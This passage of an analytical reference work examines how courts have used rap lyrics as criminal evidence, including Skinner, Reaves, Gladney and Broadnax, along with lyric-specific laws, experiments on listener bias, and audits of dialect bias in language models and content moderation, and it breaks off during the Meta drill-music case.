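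Skinner admitted arranging a drug deal with Peterson that night, but said he ran when he heard shots. He left his car behind, and police found three notebooks of rap lyrics in it. Skinner had written lyrics since childhood and produced some of his work with a music label. He wrote many of the verses in the notebooks in the first person, under the name "Real Threat".

The first jury could not agree on a verdict. At the second trial, a detective read from the notebooks without interruption for 13 pages of the transcript. Jurors heard verses about shootings, dismemberment and rape, although the case had nothing to do with violence against women. The prosecution did not explain the slang or claim that any verse described the attack on Peterson, and it conceded that Skinner had written many of the verses long before the shooting. The jury convicted him of attempted murder, and the judge sentenced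 him to 30 years in prison.

Without the lyrics, the case depended heavily on Peterson's word. Skinner blamed Joseph Ward, who had a dispute with Peterson and had been found by police in the area that night. Peterson's cousin testified that Peterson had told her Ward was the gunman, though she had earlier told police that it was Skinner.

### What the lyrics were supposed to prove

The prosecution offered the lyrics as proof of motive and intent, which the rule against propensity evidence allows. LaVecchia, writing for a unanimous court, checked whether they could prove either. Whoever shot Peterson seven times clearly meant to kill him, so nobody disputed intent. Skinner denied being the shooter, but the prosecution had not offered the lyrics to identify him. The two sides did dispute motive, but Peterson had already told the jury about the missing money, so the lyrics could only make his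 story sound more believable.

Jurors could easily have taken one verse as an account of how Skinner treats people who cross him. Its narrator shoots a man who "wouldn't listen", hitting him twice in the head and six times in the ribs, and Peterson also had wounds to the head and chest. But nobody had shown that the verse was anything other than fiction, and if Skinner wrote it before the attack, it cannot have been a report of what happened.

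The court ordered a new trial. LaVecchia noted that nobody assumes Bob Marley shot a sheriff or that Edgar Allan Poe buried a man under his floorboards. Under the court's test, jurors may hear lyrics, poems and other fiction as proof of motive or intent only if the work has a "strong nexus" to the crime, a specific link between its details and the facts of the case. The judge must also weigh the work's probative value against the prejudice it could cause, consider whether other evidence could make the same point, and cut anything irrelevant or inflammatory.

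This New Jersey test is also stricter than the federal rule. The judge must exclude lyrics if their prejudicial effect outweighs their probative value at all, whereas the federal rule allows exclusion only if it does so "substantially".

LaVecchia gave two examples of lyrics with a close enough link to the crime. A Kentucky man charged with murdering his wife had made a home video in which he rapped for nearly seven minutes about murdering her. In Indiana, police found a woman's body in the trunk of her stepson's car, and he had written a line about the police pulling someone from "the trunk of my car". She added that a rapped confession is still a confession, and that courts should judge it under the ordinary rules on relevance and prejudice.

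The court's only earlier ruling on lyrics fits the 2014 test less well. In 2001 it upheld the use of a few lines about killing from the notebook of a man who lured two pizza delivery men to an abandoned house and shot them dead. The lines mention guns, a break-in and taking people's money, but not a delivery. LaVecchia distinguished the case partly because the killings had no obvious motive and the other evidence of guilt was overwhelming. Those facts may explain why prosecutors wanted the lines and why the lines did little harm, but they don't connect the words to that crime. A judge who applied the test strictly would probably exclude the lines.

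### Two invented verses

Take the invented pharmacy robbery from the start of this reference work, and suppose that the robber called the pharmacist "Doc Ray", left by the loading door and dropped a gray glove in the snow. The police have released none of this. They find two verses on the defendant's phone. The first goes:

*Run up in the store with the mask and the nine,*
*Clean out the register, gone in no time.*

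This verse fails, because a mask, a pistol and an empty register fit most robberies of shops and a great many songs. The second verse goes:

*Told Doc Ray be cool, then I slid out the loading door,*
*One gray glove in the snow that I can't go back for.*

This verse very probably passes, because few people could have written it without being at the robbery or hearing about it from someone who was. It contains no violence, so a classifier scoring the two verses for violent content would probably rank the first one higher.

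The judge would still need to know when he wrote the verse. If a detective had shown him the glove during questioning and he wrote the verse in his cell that night, mentioning the glove would show only that he remembered what he had been shown. The judge would have to check the date on the file and the record of the interview, because the verse itself doesn't show when he learned about the glove.

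### Rap videos as a test of understanding

Texas's highest criminal court split five to four in the case of Larry Jean Hart, who was serving life without parole for his part in a 2017 murder and burglary. Prosecutors had played two rap videos at his trial to show his "level of sophistication" and his ability to understand what other people were communicating, according to the ABA Journal. Hart testified that one, called "I Won't Tell", was "just a song." In the other, he appeared to lip-synch lyrics, which he said another rapper had written, about weapons and being a "trap king", or successful drug dealer.

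In May 2024 the court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had improperly used the videos to attack Hart's testimony, as KERA News' *Texas murder conviction that used rap videos as evidence overturned* (2024) reported. McClure (2024) wrote for the majority in *Larry Jean Hart v. the State of Texas*. The videos were poor evidence for the prosecutors' stated purpose, because mouthing someone else's words reveals very little about how well a man follows a conversation. If Hart's verbal ability mattered, the jury could judge it from the long testimony he had just given.

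According to TDCAA (2024), an association of Texas prosecutors, the majority refused Hart's request for a firm rule that would exclude art, including lyrics, unless it truthfully narrates the offense.

One of the dissents, published by the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2024), argued that the evidence did contradict Hart's testimony. Hart had said he didn't own a gun and saw nobody with one on the night of the murder, but his Facebook posts suggested that he was familiar with guns and knew they needed to be hidden. The posts are better evidence than the lip-synched song because they look like his own statements. But his familiarity with guns doesn't prove that he saw one that night.

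### A slang expert in ten minutes

On August 29, 2016, a gunman in Brooklyn shot and killed Nashon Henry in Henry's van, then left in a gray Nissan. Prosecutors presented evidence that Idrissa Reaves was driving the Nissan and had followed the van for about 40 minutes before the shooting. The police never identified the gunman. One of the charges against Reaves, criminal facilitation, required proof that he believed he was probably helping someone who intended to commit murder.

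In *People v Reaves* (2025), decided by the Appellate Division, Second Department, the only direct evidence of the defendant's state of mind was a rap song he had performed over a recorded phone line while awaiting trial at Rikers Island. The trial judge ruled that jurors could hear it if someone qualified explained the slang. The next morning the prosecutors had no expert, and the judge gave them "ten minutes" to "get somebody".

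They returned with an investigator from their own office who had never testified as an expert on slang. He had taken training on gangs, which the case did not involve, and had watched rap videos, which he said he could understand largely through "common sense." New York allows expert testimony only on matters beyond an ordinary juror's knowledge, so if he was right, the jurors did not need an expert.

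The investigator interpreted the song line by line. He said one phrase could mean poor, drunk, high or otherwise impaired, then said that "contextually" the line described an impaired person who wanted to take part in a shooting. He read another line as a reference to supplying a gun. The song mentions Chris Paul, a basketball player known for his passing, and the investigator took this to mean that the writer was proud of giving an assist. He admitted guessing at some meanings, but the readings he settled on matched the prosecution's account of the crime.

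On cross-examination, he agreed that lyrics can have double meanings and that nothing in this song indicated when its events took place. He also said that someone else had apparently contributed about three lines, but he could not tell which ones. Some of his readings suggested a paid killing. Prosecutors had not charged one, but in closing, the prosecutor called the shooting a "hit" 12 times.

The jury acquitted Reaves of murder and convicted him of facilitation. In September 2025 the appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial, although it found the evidence legally sufficient to convict him.

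The investigator's reasoning was circular. He used the prosecution's theory to choose among several possible meanings, and the prosecutor then presented his choices as support for the theory. It would have been fairer to ask someone who knew rap but had not heard about the case what the song described. A company could easily repeat the mistake by giving a language model a user's lyrics together with a police report and asking what the lyrics mean. The company should first ask for the model's reading of the lyrics alone, along with any other plausible readings, and then supply the report.

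New York courts have often let police officers explain slang in recorded calls. In 2012 the same appeals court approved officers' testimony about written rap lyrics without considering whether they were qualified. *Reaves* cites a Massachusetts decision that expertise in gangs does not by itself make an officer an expert in rap. Jamal Knox's trial judge relied on an officer who had learned the slang in the neighborhood. *Reaves* gives defense lawyers a stronger basis for challenging such a witness.

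### Thirty seconds of Bankroll Freddie

Freddie Gladney, who records as Bankroll Freddie, faced drug and gun charges in Arkansas. Prosecutors said he discussed marijuana and firearms in calls the FBI had intercepted. At trial, prosecutors played four clips from his videos, lasting 3, 4, 10 and 13 seconds. The clips contained terms he had also used on the phone, such as "bow" for a pound, and a reference to a "switch" that makes a Glock pistol fully automatic.

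A federal appeals court upheld this use of the lyrics on August 28, 2026. In *United States of America v. Freddie Gladney, III*, Judge Kelly (2026) reasoned that the clips helped show Gladney knew what the words meant. She noted that prosecutors had not played full songs and that Gladney had not pointed to anything irrelevant or inflammatory in the clips.

This is a sound use of lyrics because it doesn't require them to be true. A rapper who uses "bow" correctly knows the word, whether he sells marijuana or only raps about it. The defense expert, law professor Andre Cummings, testified that performers of "trap rap" adopt a persona and that one who didn't understand drug and gun terms "would be laughed off stage". His testimony explains well how an innocent musician might learn the vocabulary, but it also supports the prosecution's point that Gladney understood it.

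Kelly went further, however, and left jurors to assess whether the words reflected Gladney's "personal lifestyle" or his art. Inferring how a man lives from his lyrics needs much stronger evidence than inferring which words he knows, and 30 seconds of slang is not enough.

The jury convicted Gladney of a marijuana conspiracy and of possessing a gun to further drug trafficking, among other counts, and he received 12 and a half years. Although the jurors had heard him rap about switches, they acquitted him of possessing a machine gun and specifically found that he did not have a switch with his pistol. On that charge at least, they did not treat the song as a confession.

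The same court had been less careful that June, in a case about a Kansas City music group named 246. Its star, Ladele Smith, rapped about selling drugs and making $15,000 a week in profit, and in another clip said he had killed someone's friend. In an interview, his friend David Duncan described what Smith said as "100% authentic". In *United States of America v. Roy O. Franklin, Jr*, Judge Kobes (2026) called the relevance of this material "obvious" and the risk of unfair prejudice small, since the clips took up less than 12 minutes of a three-week trial.

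The drug lyrics had some relevance to a charge of drug trafficking. Admitting the line about a killing is harder to justify, because none of Smith's convictions was for murder. Duncan's claim of authenticity deserves little weight, since rappers have a commercial reason to make such claims. The group's sound engineer testified that the lyrics conveyed "a persona of a certain lifestyle" to sell albums. If admitting the lyrics was an error, it probably did not change the verdict, because the prosecution had controlled drug purchases, recorded calls, surveillance video and 295 grams of heroin from a house the group used. Smith was sentenced to 35 years and Duncan to 30.

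A federal judge in Brooklyn wrote in 2024 that nearly every rap album in the Billboard Top 200 refers to drugs, violence or both, a passage the New York court quoted in *Reaves*. She concluded from earlier rulings that lyrics are relevant only if they have a specific factual link to the alleged crime. Under that standard, the relevance of most of Smith's lyrics would have been doubtful, so similar verses may go to a jury in one federal court but not in another.

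### Lyrics that named the dead man

In April 2022, Billy Barrino was filming a music video with a group in Monroe, North Carolina, when an argument broke out. According to witnesses, Jaleel Nivens started shouting, then drew a gun and shot at the ground near Barrino's feet. Barrino shoved him back and fired twice, killing him. Prosecutors argued that the killing was revenge for the death of Barrino's brother, whom Nivens's cousin had killed in 2021. In jail before his trial, Barrino wrote lyrics that mentioned both Nivens and his brother.

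The North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the use of those lyrics and Barrino's life sentence for first-degree murder, according to *Rap Lyrics Deemed Admissible In North Carolina Murder Case* (Paul, 2026). The lyrics are far more closely linked to the crime than those in *Skinner* because they named the victim and bore on the disputed question of why Barrino fired.

The names are enough to show that the lyrics are about the case, but how strongly the lyrics support the prosecution's version depends on what he wrote about the two men. If he wrote that Nivens died for what his family had done, that would be strong evidence of revenge. The evidence would be much weaker if he only mourned the brother and mentioned Nivens, because a man who had fired in self-defense might also think about both deaths in jail.

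### What prosecutors can fairly say

The best argument for using lyrics as evidence is that some of them disclose facts. If a defendant had described the trunk of his car or the murder of his wife in a letter, jurors would read the letter, and it would be odd to exclude the same words because they rhyme. Overton (2026) notes in *Violent Music is Not Evidence of Violent Crime* that London's Metropolitan Police make a similar argument about drill, a style of rap.

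Lyrics can also matter most when the other evidence is thin. In a Maryland case against a man named Montague, jurors heard his rap while matching details from the crime appeared on a whiteboard. His lawyer said there was "scant other evidence" and called the rap "the nail in the coffin so to speak", according to Courthouse News. A prosecutor would say that the jury most needs the lyrics in such a case. But a misreading would also do the most damage there, so the judge should be especially sure that the details match.

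Courts have admitted several lyrics that defendants wrote in jail. Nevada's highest court upheld the murder and robbery convictions of Deyundrea Holmes, who had objected to the use of "inflammatory rap lyrics" he wrote in a California jail (Pickering (2013), in *Holmes v. State*). Unlike Skinner's older verses, a song written after a crime can describe it. But a defendant awaiting trial usually knows what prosecutors say he did, so lyrics that match their account are weaker evidence than lyrics containing details only the culprit knew.

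In *Skinner*, New Jersey's attorney general argued that rap is now so popular that violent lyrics are unlikely to shock a jury. This is probably partly true, but rap's popularity also makes any one violent verse weaker evidence about its author.

Prosecutors also rely on the judge's power to tell jurors how they may use the evidence. The judge in Skinner's trial told the jury to consider the lyrics only as evidence of motive and intent. LaVecchia thought that 13 pages of violent lyrics were still very likely to prejudice the jury against Skinner, and it is hard to see how jurors could have followed the instruction when the lyrics had so little to do with motive or intent.

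### Ruling on one song at a time

Judges can admit some of a rapper's lyrics and exclude others. In the federal murder-for-hire case against the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, the judge admitted four of 13 excerpts.

A Dallas judge did something similar in July 2026 before the trial of Markies Conway, known as Yella Beezy, for the murder of a rival rapper, Mo3. *Most of Yella Beezy's rap lyrics can't be used as evidence* (Duke, 2026) and *Judge rules Yella Beezy's rap lyrics to be used in capital murder* (Paul, 2026) seemed to contradict each other. Paul's *Judge Allows Some Yella Beezy Songs In Mo3 Murder Trial* largely explains the difference. The judge allowed two of Conway's songs and one by Mo3, all connected to their feud, and excluded others that prosecutors said revealed a motive. Jurors could also see some interviews and social media posts. Mo3's song could not be a confession by Conway,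 but it may have helped show how bitter the feud was.

On November 11, 2026, six years to the day after Mo3's death, the jury convicted Conway of capital murder, and he received life in prison without parole (Stern, 2026, *Rapper Yella Beezy Sentenced to Life in Prison After Being Found Guilty*). Prosecutors argued that he had paid a gunman $40,000, according to KFRU's *Yella Beezy Convicted of Capital Murder in Mo3 Killing* (2026). A feud in song may help explain why someone would want a rival dead, but prosecutors needed other evidence to prove the payment.

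On May 18, 2026, the Kansas Supreme Court heard the appeal of Deon Eugene Austin, who is serving a life sentence with no chance of parole for 53 years. His lawyers argue that the lyrics used against him were irrelevant and prejudicial, according to USA TODAY Network's *Are rap lyrics criminal evidence in Kansas or just artistic expression?* (2026).

### Laws about creative work

Most of these judges applied general rules of evidence. California has a special rule, section 352.2 of its Evidence Code, in force since 2023. Under it, judges must treat creative work as having minimal value as a literal account unless the defendant made it near the time of the crime, it is similar enough to the crime, or it contains details that were not public. They must also consider the risk that jurors will take the work as proof of a violent character and the risk of racial bias. The rule does not presume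 that lyrics are inadmissible or give prosecutors a special burden of proof. Prosecutors brought Lil Durk's case in Los Angeles, but the statute did not govern it because federal courts use federal rules.

The California test is weaker than it first appears because it joins its conditions with "or". A stock verse about guns could escape the presumption of minimal value just because its author wrote it the week before a shooting. A verse written close to a crime could be about that crime, but only specific details would show that it is.

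Louisiana's 2023 law uses the state's rule on character evidence to target the argument that someone who raps about violence must be violent, but it still lets prosecutors offer lyrics for other purposes. Maryland's measure, the PACE Act, goes further by excluding lyrics by default and requiring the prosecution to justify an exception.

The proposed federal Restoring Artistic Protection Act, or RAP Act, would do the same in federal courts. A New York bill described in *Reaves* has very similar terms. It would presume that a defendant's creative work is inadmissible, and prosecutors would have to prove four things by clear and convincing evidence:

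- The defendant meant the work literally, or adopted its literal meaning if someone else created it.
- The work refers to the specific facts of the alleged crime.
- It is relevant to a fact that the two sides dispute.
- It adds something that other admissible evidence does not.

Reaves's song would probably have failed the bill's first requirement, since even the prosecution's expert agreed that such lyrics are not always literal. Skinner's notebooks would also have been easy to exclude under the bill, because the prosecution never claimed that they described the shooting.

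But the bill would probably also exclude the clips of Bankroll Freddie, which prosecutors offered to show that he knew certain words. That use does not require the lyrics to be literal or to refer to a specific crime. Lawmakers could fix this with a narrow exception for vocabulary, limited to clips as short as his. Without one, prosecutors would usually lose little, because they can often prove that a defendant knew a word by playing a call in which he used it.

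## Broadnax v. Texas: lyrics as a forecast of danger, and experiments on readers' bias

Prosecutors used Vonte Skinner's notebooks to explain a past shooting. In Dallas in 2009, after a jury had convicted James Broadnax of murder, prosecutors read from his notebooks to show what he would do next. Texas jurors can't choose a death sentence unless they find that the defendant is likely to be dangerous in the future. The jury chose death, and Texas executed Broadnax on April 30, 2026.

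### Two killings in Garland

Shortly after 1 a.m. on June 19, 2008, a man cycling home from work found the bodies of Stephen Swan and Matthew Butler outside their recording studio in Garland, a Dallas suburb. Broadnax, who was 19, and his cousin Demarius Cummings had gone there to rob someone. Broadnax rapped, so he had struck up a conversation with the two men about their studio. That evening, police stopped the cousins in Swan's car about 150 miles away, according to *Brief in Opposition* by the Dallas prosecutors Creuzot and Yeatts (2026).

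In television interviews from jail, Broadnax said that he alone had shot both men, that he felt no remorse and that he hoped for a death sentence. At trial his lawyers conceded that he was the shooter. They argued that he had been high on marijuana and PCP during the killings and was still intoxicated when he spoke to reporters. A jail nurse and the reporters testified that he had seemed lucid.

Broadnax was Black and both victims were white. His lawyers, Herzog, Signoracci and colleagues (2026), write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that prosecutors struck all seven Black candidates from a pool of 47 potential jurors, and that the judge restored one. Creuzot and Yeatts reply that nearly all of the seven had said they opposed the death penalty, and that prosecutors struck white candidates who gave the same answers. The courts accepted this explanation, although two U.S. Supreme Court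 justices would have reversed the judgment in 2024.

### What the jurors read

Police had found two spiral notebooks in Broadnax's suitcase in the stolen car. They contained more than 40 pages of lyrics, as well as drawings, phone numbers and notes from a job search. A police gang specialist, Barrett Nelson, agreed with the prosecutor that the general theme of the lyrics was "robbing, killing, and selling dope". Nelson also agreed that Broadnax was making the songs up, according to the trial transcript quoted in *Amici Curiae Brief of Erik Nielson* (Outlaw, Baruch and Tobey, 2026).

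Herzog and colleagues say the prosecutors left out long passages about love, regret and redemption. Prosecutors called the lyrics a "self-admission" of Broadnax's criminal mentality. They also argued that the lyrics showed a "gang mentality" because the root word of "gangster rap" is "gangster", an argument that would count against every performer in the genre. The defense asked the judge to instruct jurors that they could use the lyrics only for limited purposes, but the judge did not.

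Jurors also saw a photograph of a verse that Broadnax had written in his jail cell. In it he admits the robbery, mentions his "two counts of murder" and says he might tell the judge he is going to "murk" (kill) him. A few words earlier, he claims to have "bombed the whole country". The line about the charges was true and the line about the bombing was impossible, so nobody could sensibly read the verse as all fact or all fiction. Jurors could check the true line against the indictment, but they learned nothing from it that Broadnax had not already said on television.

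In closing argument, the prosecutor said Broadnax "told you what he was going to do" in his writings and then did it. During deliberations, the jurors asked for the jail verse and later for the notebooks. They returned a death sentence the same day.

### Why a forecast is a different inference

Under New Jersey's strong nexus test, courts look for details that tie a verse to a past crime, like the gray glove in the invented pharmacy robbery. When prosecutors use a verse to predict violence, there is no event to compare it with yet, so courts can't apply the test even to a very detailed verse.

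For a forecast, though, violent lyrics help only if men who write them later commit more violence than similar men who don't. Imagine 1,000 convicted murderers, 100 of whom wrote violent lyrics. Over the following years, 20 of the writers and 180 of the other 900 attack someone in prison. The rate is 20% in both groups, so the lyrics have no predictive value, even though a prosecutor could point to 20 men whose lyrics seemed to come true.

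The prosecutor in Broadnax's case came close to admitting this when he told the jury that if Broadnax had never acted on his lyrics, "maybe he'd just be another gangster rapper". On that reasoning, what set Broadnax apart from other rappers was the murders, which the jurors already knew about. His notebooks seemed to predict the murders because prosecutors read them knowing what had happened.

The rule against propensity evidence did not protect Broadnax either, because Texas law lets jurors hear evidence about a defendant's character at sentencing. An AI company makes a similar forecast when it bans a user because his stories suggest he might hurt someone, and it usually has far less information about him than the Dallas jurors had about Broadnax.

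Mistaken predictions are also harder to discover than mistaken findings about the past. Nobody can now find out whether Broadnax would have been violent if he had spent the rest of his life in prison. But new evidence can cast doubt on a finding about the past, as it did here in March 2026, when Broadnax's lawyers filed a confession from Cummings. According to Runnels (2026) in the Texas Tribune, Cummings said that he had shot both men and persuaded Broadnax to take the blame. If that is true, the prosecutor was wrong to say that Broadnax wrote about killing and then did it. DNA tests had found Cummings's DNA, and not Broadnax's, on the pistol and inside Swan's pocket. However, Cummings had little to lose by confessing, because he was already serving life without parole, according to Newsday, and his account contradicted the detailed one that Broadnax gave in 2008.

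### The petition, the artists and the answer

In February 2026, Herzog and colleagues asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. They argued that prosecutors had used the lyrics to exploit racial stereotypes, which made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. They relied partly on the 2024 ruling that overturned Larry Jean Hart's conviction because prosecutors had used his rap videos as evidence.

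Outlaw and colleagues filed a supporting brief for the scholar Erik Nielson, the rapper Killer Mike and others. It traces gangsta rap to the "toasts" of the Jim Crow South, which were rhymed first-person stories about outlaws. It also describes how record companies in the 1990s pressed new performers to adopt a gangster persona whatever their background. A teenager who wrote this way in 2008 was following a commercial formula, so Broadnax's choice of subject is weak evidence about him, though that doesn't show he was harmless.

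The brief is less convincing when it treats the lyrics' absence from the first stage of the trial as an admission that they were irrelevant. Prosecutors had a televised confession, so they hardly needed notebooks to prove guilt. The rapper Travis Scott argued in a separate brief that prosecutors can use the genre to "taint the jury, regardless of the actual content of the lyrics", as quoted in Law360's *Rappers Tell Justices Lyrics Don't Justify Death Sentence*.

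Creuzot and Yeatts answered mainly that Broadnax had raised the issue too late. Texas's highest criminal court had dismissed the claim in November 2025 without considering its merits. Creuzot and Yeatts said *Hart* had applied ordinary evidence rules and created no new constitutional right. They also argued that the lyrics made little difference. The passage about the notebooks took up nine lines, or 1.02%, of the prosecution's closing arguments, and the jurors had also asked for many other items, including school records, recordings of jail phone calls and crime scene photos.

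The line count is a poor measure, because jurors had the notebooks with them and had heard a police officer interpret them. Creuzot and Yeatts also point out that the Texas court did not mention the lyrics when it reviewed the finding of future danger in 2011. But the court was deciding whether the evidence was sufficient, not which parts of it had persuaded the jury.

Their strongest point is the other evidence. Weeks before the trial, Broadnax had attacked another inmate without provocation. He had also threatened his own lawyer and told an interviewer that he would kill again if he received a life sentence. Herzog and colleagues wrote that, apart from the lyrics, prosecutors had little to show that he was dangerous, and his only previous charge was indeed for possessing marijuana. But even allowing for bravado, what he told the interviewer is much better evidence of danger than his songs,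 because he was speaking as himself. The jury might well have chosen death without the notebooks, which makes it harder to say that the lyrics changed the outcome. It also means the prosecutors could have made their case without using the lyrics.

The U.S. Supreme Court denied the petition on April 27, according to the docket, *James Garfield Broadnax, Petitioner v. Texas* (2026), so it did not decide whether the Constitution limits the use of lyrics at sentencing. Three days later it rejected a final appeal based on Cummings's confession, and Texas executed Broadnax, who was 37, that evening. In his last statement he asked the victims' families for forgiveness and said, "Texas got it wrong. I'm innocent".

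### Seven hundred cases and four

Nielson has found roughly 700 court cases involving rap lyrics, the Associated Press reports in *Prosecutors used rap lyrics to help sentence a man to death* (Sherman and Lauer, 2026). The cases come from more than 40 states, and in some the defendant had performed lyrics someone else wrote. Andrea Dennis, a law professor who wrote a book on the subject with Nielson, gives a lower figure of at least 500, according to Freedom Forum's *Can Rap Lyrics Be Used as Evidence in Court?* The journalist Jaeah Lee looked for cases since 1950 that used fiction or non-rap lyrics and found four. Courts threw out three and overturned the conviction in the fourth.

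Researchers compiled these unofficial counts from cases they could find, so the counts probably miss many cases that ended in a guilty plea or produced no written opinion. Lee's four cases can't include Franklin Jeffries, because an appeals court upheld his conviction, so her count is also incomplete or uses a narrow definition.

The totals also don't measure how often lyrics change a verdict. Freedom Forum describes murder trials in which prosecutors used songs by Snoop Dogg and Drakeo the Ruler, and juries acquitted both rappers. In Louisiana, prosecutors presented McKinley Phipps's song "Murder, Murder, Kill, Kill" as a sign of a violent lifestyle, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. He served 21 years before the governor granted him clemency.

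The gap between 700 and four also doesn't measure bias directly, because rap contains many first-person crime stories and may be especially popular among the young men whom prosecutors charge. But if prosecutors treated all genres alike, we would expect defendants with usable rap lyrics to outnumber those with any other usable creative writing by about 175 to one. That seems unlikely, given how many people write violent stories, poems and songs of other kinds, although nobody has counted them.

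### The same words under different labels

Experiments can test for bias more directly by keeping the words the same. In 1996 the psychologist Carrie Fried gave participants lyrics by a white folk group, telling some that the song was rap and others that it was country. She also varied the race of the supposed artist. People who thought the lyrics were rap, or that the artist was Black, found them more offensive and dangerous and were more inclined to want government regulation. Outlaw and colleagues quote her finding that average responses to the country, folk or white versions tended to be favorable, while those to the rap or Black versions tended to "cross over to the unfavorable side".

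In a 1999 paper, Fried again reported that people rated the passage significantly more negatively when it was presented as rap than as country or folk. Adam Dunbar, Charis Kubrin and Nicholas Scurich found something similar in 2016. They concluded that the label "rap" was enough to produce negative judgments, and warned that judges might underestimate its effect on jurors.

Dunbar has also presented lyrics to people as rap, country or heavy metal. Sherman and Lauer report that participants overwhelmingly thought the lyrics were autobiographical when he called them rap. This matters more in criminal cases than whether people find a song offensive, because a juror who takes a verse as autobiography will treat it as a confession or a plan.

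In a 1999 experiment by Stuart Fischoff of California State University, participants read a biography of an 18-year-old Black man accused of murder, and some also read rap lyrics that he had supposedly written. Those who saw the lyrics were more likely to believe he was guilty, according to Freedom Forum. But the experiment compared rap lyrics with no lyrics, so it can't separate prejudice against rap from a reaction to violent writing of any kind.

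### What these experiments leave open

The genre label would justify taking rap lyrics more literally than country lyrics if rappers described their own crimes more often than country singers do. Outlaw and colleagues acknowledge that performers often advertise rap as "real", which gives participants who believe the advertising a reason to read the lyrics that way, but the advertising isn't evidence of such a difference. Genre also can't explain why people judged the same words more harshly when Fried attributed them to a Black artist.

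The results are less informative about actual verdicts. Participants rate a passage in a few minutes, without sitting through a trial, hearing a defense lawyer explain the genre or arguing with 11 other jurors. They also know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer. Real jurors may correct or reinforce each other's prejudices. Broadnax's jurors had also watched him describe the killings on television, and evidence like that could make the effect of a label much smaller. An average difference between groups also can't show what influenced a particular jury.

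Another difference is that participants in these experiments judged whether lyrics were offensive, true to life or evidence of guilt, while Broadnax's sentencing concerned whether he would hurt someone in the future. The bias could well carry over, since someone who takes lyrics as autobiography will probably expect more violence from their author, but that is an inference from the results.

More tests by people with no stake in the issue would also help. Kubrin coauthored the *Rap on Trial* guide for defense attorneys, and Outlaw and colleagues wrote for one side of a lawsuit. These ties are no reason to dismiss a controlled experiment, and Fried published her first results two decades before Kubrin's.

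### Dialect bias in language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have acquired some of the same associations. Most of the evidence concerns dialect rather than music. Many rap lyrics use African American English, which has its own consistent grammar, such as using "be" for habitual actions and omitting "is" in some sentences.

Researchers often study attitudes to dialect with a "matched guise" experiment, in which people originally heard the same speaker in two languages or accents and judged the speaker's character each time. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to text in a 2024 *Nature* article. The models they tested, which are now old, were more likely to recommend convicting hypothetical defendants who used African American English, and more likely to recommend a death sentence.

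Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran a newer test on 19 models available in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The test used 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about them, for about 144,000 answers in all. The table shows how many more or fewer times per 100 the models answered "yes" to the African American English version than to the standard one.

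| Question about the text or its writer | Average difference per 100 answers | Models that differed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | 77 fewer | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | 69 fewer | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | 31 fewer | 19 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | 15 more | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | 9 more | 18 of 19 |

The largest differences partly reflect convention, since a rating of "unprofessional" may match the view of many employers. The smaller differences matter more for a safety classifier and are harder to justify, because translating a sentence into another dialect does not make its writer angrier. The difference for anger was statistically significant in nine of the 19 models. These results don't show how the models would score a threat or a song, and 20 pairs of messages written for an experiment are a narrow sample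 of how people write. Developers have also released newer models since.

Törnberg ran a similar experiment with names. Compared with people with typically white names, models called people with typically Black names aggressive only about one more time per 100 and rated them slightly more hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected for the bias auditors most often look for. A company that tested its classifier only by swapping names could therefore conclude that the classifier was fair despite the larger effect of dialect, which removing names from a text would do little to reduce.

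The problem extends beyond American dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, examined housing-related judgments about speakers of four kinds of English, including Nigerian Pidgin, and found bias linked to both race and the prestige of the dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared texts directly, so there is reason for caution in asking a model to rank flagged messages against one another.

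### Errors in both directions

Commercial moderation tools make related mistakes. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate speech, and flagged reclaimed slurs and content about Black people too often. They also missed implied or coded hate speech. The audit did not test lyrics, but its finding about slurs is relevant to rap, where a word that is normally a racial insult can be a term of affection, as Outlaw and colleagues note.

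*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen requests to image generators. One filter gave harmless prompts in African American English higher toxicity scores. OpenAI's moderation tool, by contrast, missed more harmful content when it was in that dialect. Tests with typos indicated that the filters were reacting to features of the dialect, not just to unfamiliar spelling.

Because the two kinds of filter err in opposite directions, the same correction won't work for both. Raising the threshold for everyone who writes in African American English would reduce false positives from the first kind, but it would make the second kind miss even more real threats, some of them against other speakers of the dialect. The operator has to measure false positives and false negatives separately for each dialect before deciding what to change.

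None of these tests varied the genre label, so they suggest that AI systems could plausibly be biased against rap but don't demonstrate it. An operator could easily run Fried's experiment on its own classifier by submitting the same violent verse as rap, as country and with no label, in two dialects, and comparing the scores. It should compare the versions with each other and not only with human ratings, because human raters may share the bias, as Fried's participants did, and a biased classifier would then appear accurate.

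## A drill song removed by Meta at the request of London police

In January 2022 Meta removed a clip of a London rap song from Instagram because it considered the clip a veiled threat. Meta mistakenly took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, but experts consulted for the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) said the words meant "gun" and "shot". The Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts, reversed the removal because Meta did not have enough evidence that the clip was a credible threat.

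### One clip and 164 other removals

The song, "Secrets Not Safe" by Chinx (OS), is drill, a style of rap popular with young Black people in Britain. Drill artists often describe local feuds in the first person, and boasting about violence is part of the genre. An Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers that promoted British music posted a 21-second clip of the video to announce the song's release.

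In the clip, Chinx (OS) says he is going to "leave somebody upset". He raps that he once showed someone the gun that wounded another man, mocks rivals who have never carried out a drive-by shooting, and describes firing into a crowd.

Soon afterward, London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta asking it to review all content containing the song. The police described gang murders in the city and warned that the song could provoke retaliation, but did not claim that the song broke the law. Meta's policy specialists concluded that the verse referred to a 2017 shooting and acted as a "threatening call to action", and they removed the clip.

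The account's owner appealed within hours. Meta did not normally allow appeals against its specialists' decisions, because the ordinary moderators who heard appeals lacked the background information the specialists used. By mistake, this appeal reached an ordinary moderator, who found nothing wrong with the clip and restored it. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again. It notified the owner of both removals but never mentioned the police.

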